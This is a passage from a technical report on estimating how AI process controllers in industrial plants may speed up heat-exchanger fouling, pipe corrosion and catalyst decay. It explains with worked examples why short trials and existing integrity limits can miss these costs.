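The clean value has to be for the same flow, because slower water transfers heat less well even through a clean wall. If the water side accounts for half of the clean resistance, cutting its flow by 20% lowers U from 1,000 to about 911. An engineer who kept using 1,000 as the clean value would calculate a fouling resistance of nearly 0.0001 when there was no deposit. A controller that raises the flow causes the opposite error, which hides real fouling.

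Pressure drop provides a second estimate of fouling. In turbulent flow, the pressure drop along a tube rises roughly with the square of the flow, so the engineer divides it by the flow squared before comparing measurements from different dates. At a fixed flow, the pressure drop varies inversely with about the fifth power of the bore. A 0.24 mm layer in a 20 mm tube raises it by 13%, and a rough deposit raises it further. Aged coke conducts heat better than fresh deposit and can narrow a tube with relatively little loss of heat transfer, so the two estimates together are more informative than either alone.

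### One month and twelve

In an illustrative example, two identical exchangers have a clean U of 1,000 W/m²K. Fouling resistance grows by 0.00002 m²K/W a month under the baseline controller and by 0.00004 under the AI controller.

| Months since cleaning | U, baseline controller | U, AI controller | AI-run exchanger is worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 962 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 943 | 893 | 5.4% |
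| 6 | 893 | 806 | 9.7% |
| 12 | 806 | 676 | 16.2% |

If the measurement error is 5%, the 1.9% gap in the heat transfer coefficient (U) after the first month is too small to detect, even though the AI controller is fouling its exchanger twice as fast as the baseline. A 5% error in U corresponds to an error of 0.00005 in fouling resistance (R), or two and a half months of baseline growth. Switching controllers daily on one exchanger makes it even harder to tell which one caused the fouling, because each day adds only about 0.000001 to R.

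An error of this size is realistic. Casolo (2026), in *Classical heat exchanger fouling-resistance laws as first-moment identities of additive stochastic deposition*, cites an uncertainty of 4.6% in the overall heat transfer coefficient of an industrial exchanger. To estimate this uncertainty, Casolo takes the square root of the sum of the squared percentage errors in the flow, the stream's temperature change and the log-mean temperature difference. With a flow error of 0.5%, temperature sensors accurate to 0.1 degrees, a temperature change of 20 degrees and a log-mean temperature difference of 30 degrees, the result is about 1%.

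That figure covers random error in a single reading. A constant sensor offset cancels when the engineer looks only at changes in R, but drift doesn't. In the water example, a cold-outlet sensor that drifts half a degree high makes U look about 3% higher, enough to hide nearly two months of baseline fouling.

### Growth curves

Fouling resistance, R, usually grows in one of three ways, sometimes after an initial period with no measurable fouling. In linear growth, R rises by the same amount each month. In falling-rate growth, it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. In asymptotic growth, it levels off.

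Kern and Seaton's model describes the levelling off as a balance between deposition and removal. For particles in a stream with velocity u and particle concentration C,

dR/dt = k_d × u × C − k_r × u² × R

The first term is the rate at which particles arrive and stick. The second is the rate at which the flow carries deposit away, which rises with the drag on the wall (roughly u²) and with the amount already there. The constants k_d and k_r come from fitting records. Starting from a clean surface, the solution is

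R(t) = R∞ × (1 − e^(−kt)), with k = k_r × u² and R∞ = k_d × C / (k_r × u)

Halving the flow could make an exchanger look cleaner during a trial but leave it dirtier in the long run. Fewer particles arrive, so R at first grows half as fast, but the plateau R∞ is twice as high and takes four times as long to approach. If, for illustration, 1/k is two months at full flow, then after three months R has reached 63% of the full-flow plateau in the half-flow exchanger and 78% in the full-flow one. The half-flow exchanger becomes the dirtier of the two after just under five months and ends with twice the deposit.

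Casolo shows mathematically that erosion, chunks breaking off at random and a surface running out of places to stick can all produce the same average fouling curve. A plateau is therefore not evidence that the flow is scouring the surface, though engineers often treat it that way. A good fit gives a growth rate and, if the curve levels off, a time scale, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. To learn how flow or temperature changes the rate, engineers have to compare records from different operating conditions. The proof assumes steady operation and a deposit that doesn't age, and Casolo leaves tests on plant records to later work.

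The growth rate is usually enough to plan a cleaning well in advance. If the owner cleans at R = 0.00024, the exchangers in the table need cleaning after twelve months under the baseline controller and six under the AI controller. Casolo finds that uncertainty in the average growth rate causes most of the uncertainty in such forecasts until the limit is only a few sampling periods away.

### The Ebert-Panchal threshold

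Slower flow is tempting because pumping power falls roughly with the cube of the flow. A model that Ebert and Panchal introduced in 1995 for crude oil shows what it can cost:

dR/dt = a × Re^b × exp(−E / (R_g × T_f)) − γ × τ_w

The first term is deposition. T_f is the film temperature in kelvin, which lies between the wall and bulk oil temperatures, and R_g is the gas constant. The activation energy E sets how steeply deposition rises with temperature. Re is the Reynolds number, which is proportional to velocity and indicates how turbulent the flow is. In the original fit b was −0.88, so faster flow reduced deposition. The second term is the wall shear stress τ_w, the drag of the oil on the wall, multiplied by a fitted constant γ. If the second term is larger than the first, the model predicts no fouling. The threshold is the set of temperatures and flows at which the two terms are equal.

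Suppose that at full flow the deposition term is 1.0 and the shear term is 1.2, in arbitrary units, so the exchanger stays clean. The AI controller then cuts the flow by 20%, which saves about 49% of the pumping power. Deposition rises to 1.22, shear falls to 0.77, and R starts growing at a rate of 0.45. The furnace later burns extra fuel as a result.

Temperature can have a similar effect. Wilson and colleagues list fitted activation energies of 21 to 48 kJ/mol for refinery exchangers. With these values, a 10 °C rise from a film temperature of 230 °C increases deposition by 10% to 25%. The net rate can rise far more near the threshold. If the deposition term is 1.0 and the shear term is 0.9, a 25% rise in deposition increases the net rate from 0.1 to 0.35.

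The threshold's position varies greatly between refineries. When Wilson and colleagues applied thirteen published sets of fitted constants to the same typical preheat conditions, three sets predicted no fouling and the others predicted a wide range of rates. The fitted values of γ differ by a factor of several thousand, so in some fits the shear term hardly matters and slower flow increases fouling mainly through the deposition term. An owner should fit the model to the plant's own records and refit it when the crude changes substantially.

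Researchers also disagree about what the shear term means. Ebert and Panchal first described it as removal of deposit, but Wilson and colleagues report that no systematic study has shown flow removing a crude-oil deposit once it has formed. They call the term suppression, meaning that drag stops material from sticking. If they are right, restoring full flow after a low-flow trial will slow further growth but won't clean the exchanger.

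### Output against run length in ethylene furnaces

Ethylene plants pass hydrocarbons and steam through furnace tubes at 800 °C or more, which breaks the hydrocarbons into smaller molecules. Coke builds up inside the tubes, narrowing and insulating them. The burners then have to make the metal hotter to deliver the same heat, which speeds up creep. Eventually the operators take the furnace offline and burn the coke out with steam and air, which is called decoking.

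Running a cracking furnace hotter makes more ethylene but also more coke. Nabavi, Jafari and Wang (2024) examined this trade-off in simulation in *Deep Learning Aided Multi-Objective Optimization and Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Thermal Cracking*. They trained neural networks to imitate a mathematical model of a furnace, then used an optimiser to search five settings, including feed rate, outlet temperature and the share of steam. This produced a range of best compromises, from which they picked one using ranking formulas.

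| | Run length left out of the objective | Run length included |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet temperature | 824.5 °C | 810.4 °C |
| Ethylene per year | 36.7 kt | 32.6 kt |
| Propylene per year | 20.2 kt | 21.5 kt |

With run length included, the recommended furnace ran for 72 days between decokings, within a range of 30 to 76 days across the possible compromises. It made 11% less ethylene than the other recommended furnace but 6% more propylene. None of the study's objectives included the cost of decoking, and Nabavi and colleagues used a statistical formula to set the weight on run length. The result therefore shows the size of the trade-off but not which furnace would earn more.

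If a furnace makes q tonnes a day for L days and then spends d days off line for decoking, its average daily output is q × L / (L + d). In an illustrative case, an AI controller raises q by 5% but cuts L from 72 days to 36, and each decoking takes two days. The furnace is then on line 94.7% of the time instead of 97.3%, so average output rises by only 2.2%. The plant also has to pay for nearly twice as many decokings. A trial that starts after one decoking and ends before the next would show the full 5% gain.

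Other studies include these costs in the objective. Edwin and Balchen (2003), in *Dynamic Optimization and Production Planning of Thermal Cracking Operation*, planned feed, steam and cracking severity over a furnace's whole run to maximise earnings after decoking and maintenance costs. Wang and Berreni (2011), in *Modelling and dynamic optimization of thermal cracking of propane for ethylene manufacturing*, counted lost production time and decoking costs and still found that operating profit improved by 13.1%, again in simulation. An optimiser with a long enough horizon can therefore find savings even after accounting for the cost of coking.

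Industrial systems often handle coke with an operating limit. The automation supplier Emerson describes giving a furnace optimiser a maximum coking rate, chosen to achieve the desired run length. A more recent approach forecasts when the run will end. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes a system from the software company Imubit, trained on several years of refinery data, that models how firing and feed affect fouling in a heater. It predicts how fast the tube metal will heat up and how many days of running remain. Both accounts promote commercial products, so they are better evidence of what suppliers offer than of how well the products work.

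### Less air on filtration membranes

Membrane bioreactors clean sewage by drawing water through fine membranes that hold back the sludge. Air bubbles scour the membranes, and *Optimizing Air Scouring Energy for Sustainable Membrane Bioreactor Operation* attributes about a third of a full-scale system's energy use to this scouring. The usual measure of fouling here is permeability, the flow of water per square metre of membrane for each unit of pressure.

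Galizia, Comas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Specific Aeration Demand (SAD) into Flux-Step Test for Submerged Membrane*, tested three kinds of membrane in a 28-litre reactor filled with sludge from a town's treatment plant. They held the flow of water just below the level at which fouling would accelerate, cut the airflow to zero in five steps and then raised it again. Under continuous aeration, permeability fell by about 33% in two membranes and 38% in the third. Restoring the airflow stopped further loss but didn't recover the lost permeability. Some of this loss might have occurred even at constant airflow, since ordinary fouling accumulates during a test.

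The same experiment suggests that moderate cuts in air flow can be safe. Manufacturers usually recommend 0.5 to 1.5 cubic metres of air per square metre of membrane an hour, but 0.1 to 0.5 was enough to control fouling in the experiment. Once the membranes had fouled, they needed up to 1. A controller that cuts the air too far may therefore have to use more afterwards than it would have needed to prevent the fouling. When Galizia and colleagues halved the water flow, cutting the air had no visible effect, so a trial during low demand could make any air setting look harmless.

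Longer experience at full scale supports modest cuts in air. *Full-scale validation of an air scour control system for energy savings* describes a controller that adjusted the air according to the trend in permeability. Over a year, it reduced the air by 13% on average and the aeration energy by 14%, with no effect on permeability or fouling rate. Its designers had capped the reduction at 20%. At another treatment plant, described in *Methodology for Energy Optimization in Wastewater Treatment Plants. Phase III*, engineers also cut the air by 13% without a visible change. They tried blower speeds from 50 Hz down to 33 Hz and set the minimum at 43 Hz after seeing the first signs of fouling.

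Unlike an energy-only controller, the year-long controller responded to a measure of fouling. *Membrane Bioreactor Air Scour Control Model to Address Fouling* (2025) extends this idea with two limits on the membrane's resistance. Deposits build up faster above the lower limit but remain manageable until the upper one, beyond which they become increasingly hard to control.

### What cleaning restores and what it hides

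Owners can compare the cost of faster fouling with the cost of cleaning. Suppose a cleaning costs K, including labour, lost production and waste disposal, and the monthly cost of wasted energy rises by g for every month since the last one. With a cleaning every T months, the average monthly cost is

K/T + gT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/g). If K is $18,000 and g is $1,000 (illustrative figures), the best interval is six months and the average cost $6,000 a month. If an AI controller doubles g, the best interval falls to 4.2 months and the cost rises to about $8,500.

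Suppose the AI controller also saves $1,500 a month in pumping. In the first month after a cleaning, fouling costs $1,000 under the AI controller and $500 under the baseline, so the AI controller appears to be $1,000 ahead. Over full cleaning cycles, however, it costs almost $1,000 a month more than the baseline.

Cleaning removes most deposits but does not repair corrosion damage. According to *Extending furnace run length and coil life*, cleaning coke from ethylene furnaces too aggressively shortens the life of the tubes. Membrane engineers distinguish three kinds of fouling: reversible, which air or backwashing removes; irreversible, which requires chemicals; and permanent, which cannot be removed. Galizia and colleagues note that poorly controlled reversible fouling leads to irreversible fouling sooner.

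A cleaning close to a trial can also distort the comparison. If the baseline-run exchanger in the table is cleaned after twelve months and then switched to the AI controller, U rises from 806 to 1,000. Fouling under the AI controller would take six months to bring U back down to 806, and until then every before-and-after comparison would favour the AI controller.

Frequent cleaning can make the faster-fouling controller look better. With one cleaning a year, the baseline's average fouling resistance is 0.00012. With a cleaning every four months, the AI controller's is 0.00008, although its deposits grow twice as fast. The engineer should therefore calculate the growth rate separately for each period between cleanings, and record U and pressure drop just before and after each cleaning. The savings calculation should include the cost of the two extra cleanings a year.

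## Estimating corrosion from process conditions and wall thickness

Corrosion removes metal from pipes and vessels. Engineers estimate it from the conditions that drive it (temperature, flow, acidity and contaminants) or by repeatedly measuring wall thickness. A wall may take a year or more to lose enough metal for an ordinary gauge to detect, so a short trial has to rely mainly on the process log and on small pieces of test metal placed in the fluid.

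### Uniform and localised corrosion

In water, iron atoms leave the surface as dissolved ions, and acid or oxygen takes up the electrons left behind. When this happens at about the same speed everywhere, engineers call it uniform corrosion and give the rate, r, in millimetres a year. The remaining useful life is then

(t − t_min)/r

where t is the present wall thickness and t_min is the least that can safely carry the load. A pipe with 3 mm to spare (an illustrative figure) lasts 30 years at 0.1 mm a year and 10 years at 0.3.

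Localised corrosion attacks small parts of the surface. Pits form where a protective film breaks down or where dirt has settled on the metal. Fast flow can strip the film from a bend and leave the straight pipe beside it intact. Stress corrosion cracking occurs when certain chemicals contact metal under tension, often near a weld, and it can split a wall that has lost almost no thickness.

Average wall loss is a poor guide to pitting. Suppose a square metre of steel wall, 4 mm thick, has a hundred pits, each 3 mm across and 4 mm deep (illustrative figures). The wall leaks in a hundred places, but the pits have removed only about 2,800 cubic millimetres of metal, an average loss of 0.003 mm.

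Measuring more spots helps, but the deepest pit is probably somewhere the inspector didn't look. Engineers often assume that the deepest pits in equal patches of surface follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. On that assumption, the deepest pit in N patches is typically deeper than the deepest in one patch by

β × ln N

where β describes how much the patches vary. If β is 0.3 mm and the pipe has 1,000 patches, the difference is about 2.1 mm. The formula also assumes that all the patches are alike, so an inspector who measures only the easily reached straight runs can still underestimate the damage at bends.

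### What sets the rate

Corrosion reactions usually speed up exponentially with temperature, as the deposition of crude-oil fouling does. With an illustrative activation energy of 50 kJ/mol, a 10 °C rise increases the rate by 52% at 100 °C and by 17% at 338 °C. But corrosion in an open tank of water can slow as the water approaches boiling, because hotter water holds less oxygen.

Flow that is too fast or too slow can damage a pipe. Faster flow carries acid and oxygen to the wall more quickly and, above a certain speed, strips off protective layers. In slow flow, solids settle and pits form beneath them. A controller that slows the flow to save pumping power may therefore protect the pipe's bends but damage its low points.

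Acidity speeds up corrosion because hydrogen ions take up the electrons that dissolving iron leaves behind. A drop of one pH unit means ten times as many hydrogen ions, but the corrosion rate rarely rises tenfold because surface films and other reactions also affect it. Carbon dioxide makes water acidic by forming carbonic acid.

Contaminants often determine whether the attack is uniform or localised. Chloride breaks down the thin film that protects stainless steel, which leads to pits and cracks. In a cooling tower, evaporation leaves salts behind, and operators drain some of the water to remove them. Suppose the supply contains 50 mg of chloride per litre and the AI controller lets the salts reach six times their supply concentration instead of three. The plant buys less water and treatment chemical, but the water in its pipes contains 300 mg of chloride per litre instead of 150.

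To compare two controllers, an engineer can take a corrosion curve, either published or fitted to the plant's own inspections, apply it to each hour of the log, and add up the losses. Averaging the temperature first would understate the total, as it does for creep. These curves can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they estimate the ratio of losses between controllers more reliably than the years of life remaining.

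### Amine loading and the Fadhili gas plant

Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, called acid gases because they form acids in water. In an acid gas removal unit, the natural gas rises through a tower against a falling solution of amine, a chemical that binds the acid gases. The solution leaves "rich" in acid gas and goes to a second tower, where heat from steam drives the acid gas off, and the "lean" solution returns to the first. Pumping the amine and raising the steam cost money, so circulating less amine is an obvious way to save.

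At its Fadhili plant, the Saudi oil company Aramco runs such a unit with several AI controllers built by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. The controllers use a reinforcement-learning method called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. According to Yokogawa (2025), its engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, checked their reliability, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in place. They introduced the controllers section by section, in three phases, until the controllers ran the core of the process.

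The initial results were a 10% to 15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a steadier process and far less manual intervention. Yokogawa said the installation was still being evaluated in detail. The announcement gives no trial length or corrosion measurements. Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control* reports that the controllers took over areas that had needed manual operation. The baseline therefore consisted at least partly of human operators, who commonly circulate extra amine as a margin against off-specification gas.

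Later accounts add no measurements from Fadhili. Control Global's undated article *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats the first figures and also describes the evaluation as under way. A Yokogawa manager presented the company's learning controllers at a conference in July 2026, using a distillation tower at another company, ENEOS Materials, as his case study. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) lists three years of full operation there and 40% less steam, but no wall thickness or other measure of equipment condition. Ordinary inspections can be informative after three years, so that plant may already have useful evidence.

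Circulating less amine can affect corrosion because each mole of amine then has to carry more acid gas. Engineers call this ratio the loading, and they recognise it as one of the variables that govern corrosion in amine units:

rich loading = lean loading + (acid gas removed / amine circulated)

Suppose a unit removes 100 kmol of acid gas an hour with 250 kmol of amine that enters at a loading of 0.01 (illustrative figures). The amine leaves at a loading of 0.41. With 12.5% less amine, or 218.75 kmol an hour, it leaves at 0.47. Cuts of 10% to 15% give outlet loadings of 0.45 to 0.48.

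Published guidance for carbon steel commonly limits the rich loading to about 0.30 to 0.35 for monoethanolamine, 0.35 to 0.40 for diethanolamine and 0.45 to 0.50 for methyldiethanolamine. The limits differ between guides, and some are higher for stainless steel equipment. In a unit with methyldiethanolamine, the illustrative change would move the loading from below the limit into the range where the published limits differ. With diethanolamine, even the starting value of 0.41 would be slightly above the limit.

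This arithmetic shows what an owner should check and is not evidence of corrosion at Fadhili. Yokogawa's announcement doesn't name the amine or give its loading. "Amine usage" might even mean the fresh amine bought to replace losses, in which case circulation, and therefore loading, may not have changed.

Corrosion might also have fallen. Engineer Live's *AI agency* claims that less amine degradation and better thermal stability reduce maintenance and improve long-term reliability, but it offers no data. This is plausible because some products of amine breakdown are corrosive and heat speeds up the breakdown. Slower circulation also strips away less of the protective layers at bends. The net effect depends on the location, and engineers usually worry most about places where rich amine is hot or acid gas bubbles out of it, such as heat exchanger outlets and control valves.

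An owner running a similar trial should log the rich and lean loading under each controller, along with temperatures and flow speeds at those places. Lean loading matters because a controller that cuts steam too far leaves more acid gas in the returning amine. If lean loading rose from 0.01 to 0.03 in the example, rich loading would reach 0.49.

### What a gauge can detect in 90 days

An inspector usually measures a wall with an ultrasonic gauge, which times an echo from the far side of the metal. Suppose the wall loses 0.1 mm a year under the baseline controller and 0.3 mm under the AI controller, and repeat readings at one spot are typically off by 0.1 mm. In 90 days the wall would lose 0.025 mm under the baseline controller or 0.074 mm under the AI controller. Both losses are smaller than the typical error in a single reading, even though the wall corrodes three times as fast under the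 AI controller.

A pipe's wall loss is the difference between two thickness readings, each with an error of 0.1 mm, so the error in the loss is about 0.14 mm (0.1 times the square root of 2). Comparing the losses from two similar pipes, one under each controller, raises the error to 0.2 mm. The corrosion rates under the two controllers differ by 0.2 mm a year, so the difference in wall loss takes two years to reach twice the error.

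Temperature also affects the gauge reading. Sound travels about 1% more slowly in steel that is 55 degrees hotter, so an uncorrected gauge reads an 8 mm wall as 0.08 mm thicker than it is, which is enough to hide the whole 90-day loss under the AI controller. If the controller runs the pipe hotter, the inspector has to correct for the temperature or take both readings at the same pipe temperature.

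Other methods are far more sensitive, mostly because they measure test metal rather than the pipe. A coupon is a weighed strip of metal that hangs in the fluid for weeks or months. After removing and cleaning it, a technician converts its lost weight into a rate:

r = mass lost / (density × area × time)

A steel coupon with 20 square centimetres exposed would lose about 390 milligrams in 90 days if it corroded at 0.1 mm a year, and 1,160 milligrams at 0.3 mm a year. A laboratory balance can easily measure the difference. A technician can also look for pits under a microscope. But a coupon gives only one total for its whole exposure, so if the controllers alternate daily on the same line, it can't separate their effects.

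An electrical-resistance probe contains a thin metal element whose resistance rises as corrosion thins it. If the element is 0.25 mm thick and its resistance is measured to one part in a thousand, the probe can detect a loss of 0.00025 mm, which is about one day's corrosion at 0.1 mm a year. Resistance also rises with temperature, by roughly 0.4% per degree in steel. An uncorrected one-degree rise therefore looks like about four days of corrosion, so manufacturers add a second element, shielded from corrosion, to cancel the effect.

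| Method | What it measures | Smallest loss it typically detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held ultrasonic gauge | Pipe wall at chosen spots | About 0.1 mm | Pits between the spots, most cracks |
| Permanently fixed ultrasonic sensor | Pipe wall at one spot | About 0.01 mm | Everything away from the sensor |
| Electrical-resistance probe | Thinning of a test element | Under 0.001 mm | Pits and cracks in the pipe |
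| Weighed coupon | Total loss from a test strip | Under 0.001 mm, averaged over the strip | When the loss happened, cracks in the pipe |

A new probe element often corrodes faster than an old pipe until a protective film forms, so engineers should install it some weeks before the trial. In fluids with hydrogen sulphide, including rich amine, iron sulphide can coat the element. This coating conducts electricity, so the probe shows less metal loss than has occurred. A probe in a straight pipe also does not measure corrosion at a bend downstream.

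Fixed ultrasonic sensors are a good compromise where the owner already knows the weak spots. If each reading has an error of 0.01 mm, the error in the comparison falls to 0.02 mm, which is less than the 0.049 mm by which the two controllers would differ after 90 days.

### Richmond and Anacortes

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, examined two refinery accidents that show how far damage can progress without anyone acting on it. Neither involved an AI controller.

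On 6 August 2012, a pipe carrying hot oil burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees and then ignited. All of them survived, six with minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) attributes the rupture to sulfidation, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil react with iron and thin the pipe wall. The rate of thinning depends on temperature, flow, and the amount and type of sulphur.

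The pipe ran at 640 °F (338 °C). According to the CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), an interim report, the wall of the section that failed was 0.322 inches (8.2 mm) thick in 1976 and had lost an average of 90% of that thickness near the rupture by 2012, or about 0.2 mm a year. At that rate, it would lose 0.05 mm in 90 days. By standard industry values, the minimum required thickness was 0.11 inches (2.8 mm). At a constant rate, the wall would have thinned to that minimum around 2002, ten years before it burst.

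The corrosion rate probably wasn't constant. Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013) reports the board's finding that officials had seen signs of thinning over the previous decade, as the refinery processed more varied crude with more sulphur. An estimate of remaining life based on the pipe's early years would have been too long.

Neighbouring pieces of the same line also corroded at very different rates. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and the specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. The section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow just upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned considerably less. Chevron (2013) acknowledged that its existing monitoring locations could not readily detect the faster corrosion of low-silicon pipe.

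In a trial, differences in the steel can therefore outweigh a threefold difference between controllers. A probe made of modern steel may correctly show that corrosion has doubled but still badly underestimate the rate in an old low-silicon section. Engineers can find such sections by measuring every piece between welds, but only after the line has corroded enough for the differences to show. Chevron's metallurgists recommended those measurements in 2009, but the refinery didn't carry them out. The CSB found that the refinery had failed to act effectively on several such warnings over ten years. The CSB recommends steel with at least 9% chromium as safer than relying on inspection.

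In April 2010, a heat exchanger almost forty years old burst during a maintenance operation at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven employees. The cause was high-temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen enters hot steel and reacts with its carbon to form methane, whose pressure opens tiny cracks. The CSB (2014) reported that the cracks had severely weakened the carbon steel. Because they grow inside the metal, a thickness gauge can give a normal reading while the steel loses its strength. The *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) states that nobody had detected the damage before the failure.

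Tesoro had relied on the Nelson curves, industry charts that indicate the temperatures and hydrogen pressures at which steel is at risk. The CSB's *Tesoro Refinery Fatal Explosion and Fire* calls the curves unreliable because they are based on historical experience data. An AI controller can damage equipment while staying within an operating limit taken from a faulty chart.

### Operating windows and management of change

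Refineries and chemical plants have two procedures that might catch a harmful shift in operation. One is the integrity operating window, a set of limits on the process variables that affect equipment life. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584 describes three levels of limit. Crossing a critical limit requires immediate action because damage could be rapid. Crossing a standard limit leaves more time to respond, and crossing an informational limit alerts specialists to a slow trend.

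The other procedure is management of change, a documented review before a plant alters its equipment, chemicals, technology or procedures. US process-safety rules require it at plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals, except when the plant replaces a part with an equivalent one. Installing an AI controller should normally trigger a review, since it changes the control technology and how people run the unit.

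Once the plant has approved the AI controller, the controller's everyday decisions will usually trigger neither procedure. Suppose an amine unit has a standard limit of 0.50 on rich loading and its operators have kept it near 0.41 for ten years (illustrative figures). If the controller raises the loading to 0.47, no alarm sounds, and nobody has changed a procedure or any equipment. Corrosion may still speed up, because damage doesn't start suddenly at the limit. The window may also leave out loading or rely on a weekly laboratory sample.

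Gradual changes in raw materials can be missed in the same way. A refinery whose crude contains slightly more sulphur each year may stay within its approved sulphur limit throughout. A review of a plant modification might also fail to cover how a controller that keeps learning would respond to it. According to Chai, the controller at ENEOS Materials learned the plant's new behaviour after a modification in its second year, with no model change or tuning.

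Owners can close much of this gap by comparing the controller's behaviour with past operation as well as with the approved limits. In the amine example, an informational limit could alert a corrosion engineer if the monthly average loading rises above 0.44. The original review can require another review for retraining, a new objective or wider operating limits, and the plant can make each stage of approval depend on new corrosion readings.

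After the Richmond fire, the CSB called for refineries to have a team of specialists from different fields identify how each process could damage its equipment and check the safeguards. If such a team reviews an AI controller, it needs to see the hour-by-hour conditions at which the controller runs the plant, because the list of limits shows only the conditions it is allowed to use.

The inspection schedule needs the same attention, since it usually assumes that past corrosion rates will continue. A common rule for refinery pipes sets the next thickness measurement at half the remaining life or ten years away, whichever comes first. A pipe that has 3 mm of wall to spare and has corroded at 0.1 mm a year has an estimated 30 years left, so its next measurement would be due in ten years. If the rate rose to 0.3 mm a year under a new controller, the pipe would lose all 3 mm by then.

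## Estimating catalyst decay from temperature and activity

A decaying catalyst loses activity from its first day, whereas a corroding pipe carries fluid as well as a new one until it leaks. A trial of a few months can therefore often measure catalyst decay directly. But raising the reactor temperature speeds up both the reaction and the decay, so the extra output can hide the lost activity for months.

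### Coking, poisoning and sintering

Most industrial catalysts are porous pellets, and the reaction takes place at active sites on the pore walls. Coke covers these sites and blocks the pores, but burning it off usually restores most of the activity.

Poisons such as sulphur enter with the feed. Some detach from the active sites once the feed is clean again, but others stay. *A comprehensive review of catalyst deactivation and regeneration in heavy oil hydroprocessing* (2025) lists poisoning by metals from the oil as a cause of deactivation, along with coke and sintering. Burning removes the coke but leaves the metals on the catalyst.

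In sintering, heat makes tiny metal particles on the pore walls move and merge. When eight equal spheres merge into one, the new sphere has half their combined surface area. Burning doesn't split the merged particle, although a chlorine treatment can spread the metal back out on some platinum catalysts. *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration* also describes catalysts losing activity by reacting with a gas to form a vapour that escapes, or with their surroundings to form a less active solid.

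Poisoning often depends less on temperature than coking and sintering do, and more on how much contaminated feed has passed through the catalyst. A controller that raises throughput can therefore shorten the catalyst's life without making the reactor hotter.

A reactor's design often indicates how fast its catalyst decays. In *Catalyst Deactivation*, Baerns (2011) associates lifetimes of years with fixed beds that operators usually don't regenerate, and lifetimes of months with fixed beds that they take off line to regenerate. If a catalyst lasts only minutes or seconds, the plant regenerates it continuously. Faster decay in such a plant may barely affect output, so a trial should also record how much fresh catalyst the operators add and the load on the regenerator.

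### Activity and activation energy

Activity, a, is the reaction rate with the catalyst in its present state divided by the rate with fresh catalyst under the same conditions. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The reaction rate is then

rate = k(T) × a × f(C)

where k(T) is the rate constant at temperature T and f(C) depends on the concentrations of the reactants. The simplest decay law is

da/dt = −k_d(T) × a

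so at a constant temperature, activity falls by the same percentage every month.

Both k and k_d usually follow the Arrhenius equation, k = A × exp(−E/(R_g × T)), where A is a constant and R_g is the gas constant. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy molecules need to react. Few molecules have that much energy at any moment. Heating increases their number, and the increase is by a larger factor when E is higher.

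To measure k_d in a trial, an engineer divides each day's reaction rate by k(T) × f(C) to get the activity, then plots its natural logarithm against time. The downward slope of the line is k_d.

### Ten degrees hotter

Suppose an AI controller raises a reactor's temperature from 650 K to 660 K. The activation energy is 80 kJ/mol for the reaction and 160 kJ/mol for the decay, and at 650 K the catalyst loses activity at a continuous rate of 5% a month. These figures and the results calculated from them are illustrative.

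The ten degrees multiply the reaction rate by exp[(80,000/8.314) × (1/650 − 1/660)], or 1.25. The same calculation with 160,000 multiplies the decay rate by 1.57. Output therefore starts 25% higher, but the catalyst now decays at 7.8% a month. Total output after t months is

(k/k_d) × (1 − exp(−k_d × t))

with k set to 1 for the cooler run and 1.25 for the hotter one.

| Month | Activity at 650 K | Activity at 660 K | Monthly output rate, hotter run against cooler | Total output so far, hotter run against cooler |
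|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +25% | – |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | +15% | +20% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | about equal | +13% |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −11% | +8% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.21 | −29% | about equal |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −37% | −3% |

A three-month trial would show 20% more product at 660 K than at 650 K. The hotter run's monthly output falls below the cooler run's after about eight months, and its lead in total output disappears after about twenty. If the owner replaces the catalyst when its activity falls to 0.30, it lasts 24 months at 650 K and 15 months at 660 K.

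Alternating the controllers daily on one reactor would hide the problem completely. Both controllers would use the same catalyst, so the hotter days would produce about 25% more than the cooler ones throughout the trial. After three months, the cooler days would produce about 4% less than they would have without the hotter days in between, which makes the baseline controller look worse than it is.

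The example assumes a constant concentration of reactants, which is reasonable when only a small part of the feed reacts. In many reactors most of the feed reacts, so a faster reaction soon runs short of reactants. Suppose the cooler run starts by converting 90% of its feed and the reaction rate is proportional to the concentration. The hotter run then makes only 4.6% more product in the first three months. Its monthly output still falls below the cooler run's at about eight months, but the cooler run catches up in total output after only fourteen or fifteen months.

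The decay law matters even more. Thérien (1971), in *Optimization by Distributed Control of Reactors with Decaying Catalyst*, describes earlier work by Szepe, who showed that five decay equations in common use were all special cases of

da/dt = −k_d(T) × a^m

The example uses m = 1. Thérien cites experiments that gave an m of about 2 for sintering of a platinum reforming catalyst, about 3 for cracking catalysts and about 4 for sintering of silica-alumina. A higher m means decay slows more as activity falls.

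With m = 2 and the same initial decay rates, the hotter run's monthly output stays above the cooler run's until month 16, and its total output is still 7% higher after two years. After three months, the activities of the cooler and hotter runs would be 0.87 and 0.81, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for m = 1. A three-month trial could easily be too short to distinguish the two laws, so the forecast needs records from earlier runs of the same catalyst.

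The activation energy for decay also needs checking. If it were 120 kJ/mol instead of 160, the hotter run would keep its lead in total output for about 32 months. If it were 80 kJ/mol, the same as the activation energy for the reaction, the hotter run would never lose its lead.

### The best temperature over a whole run

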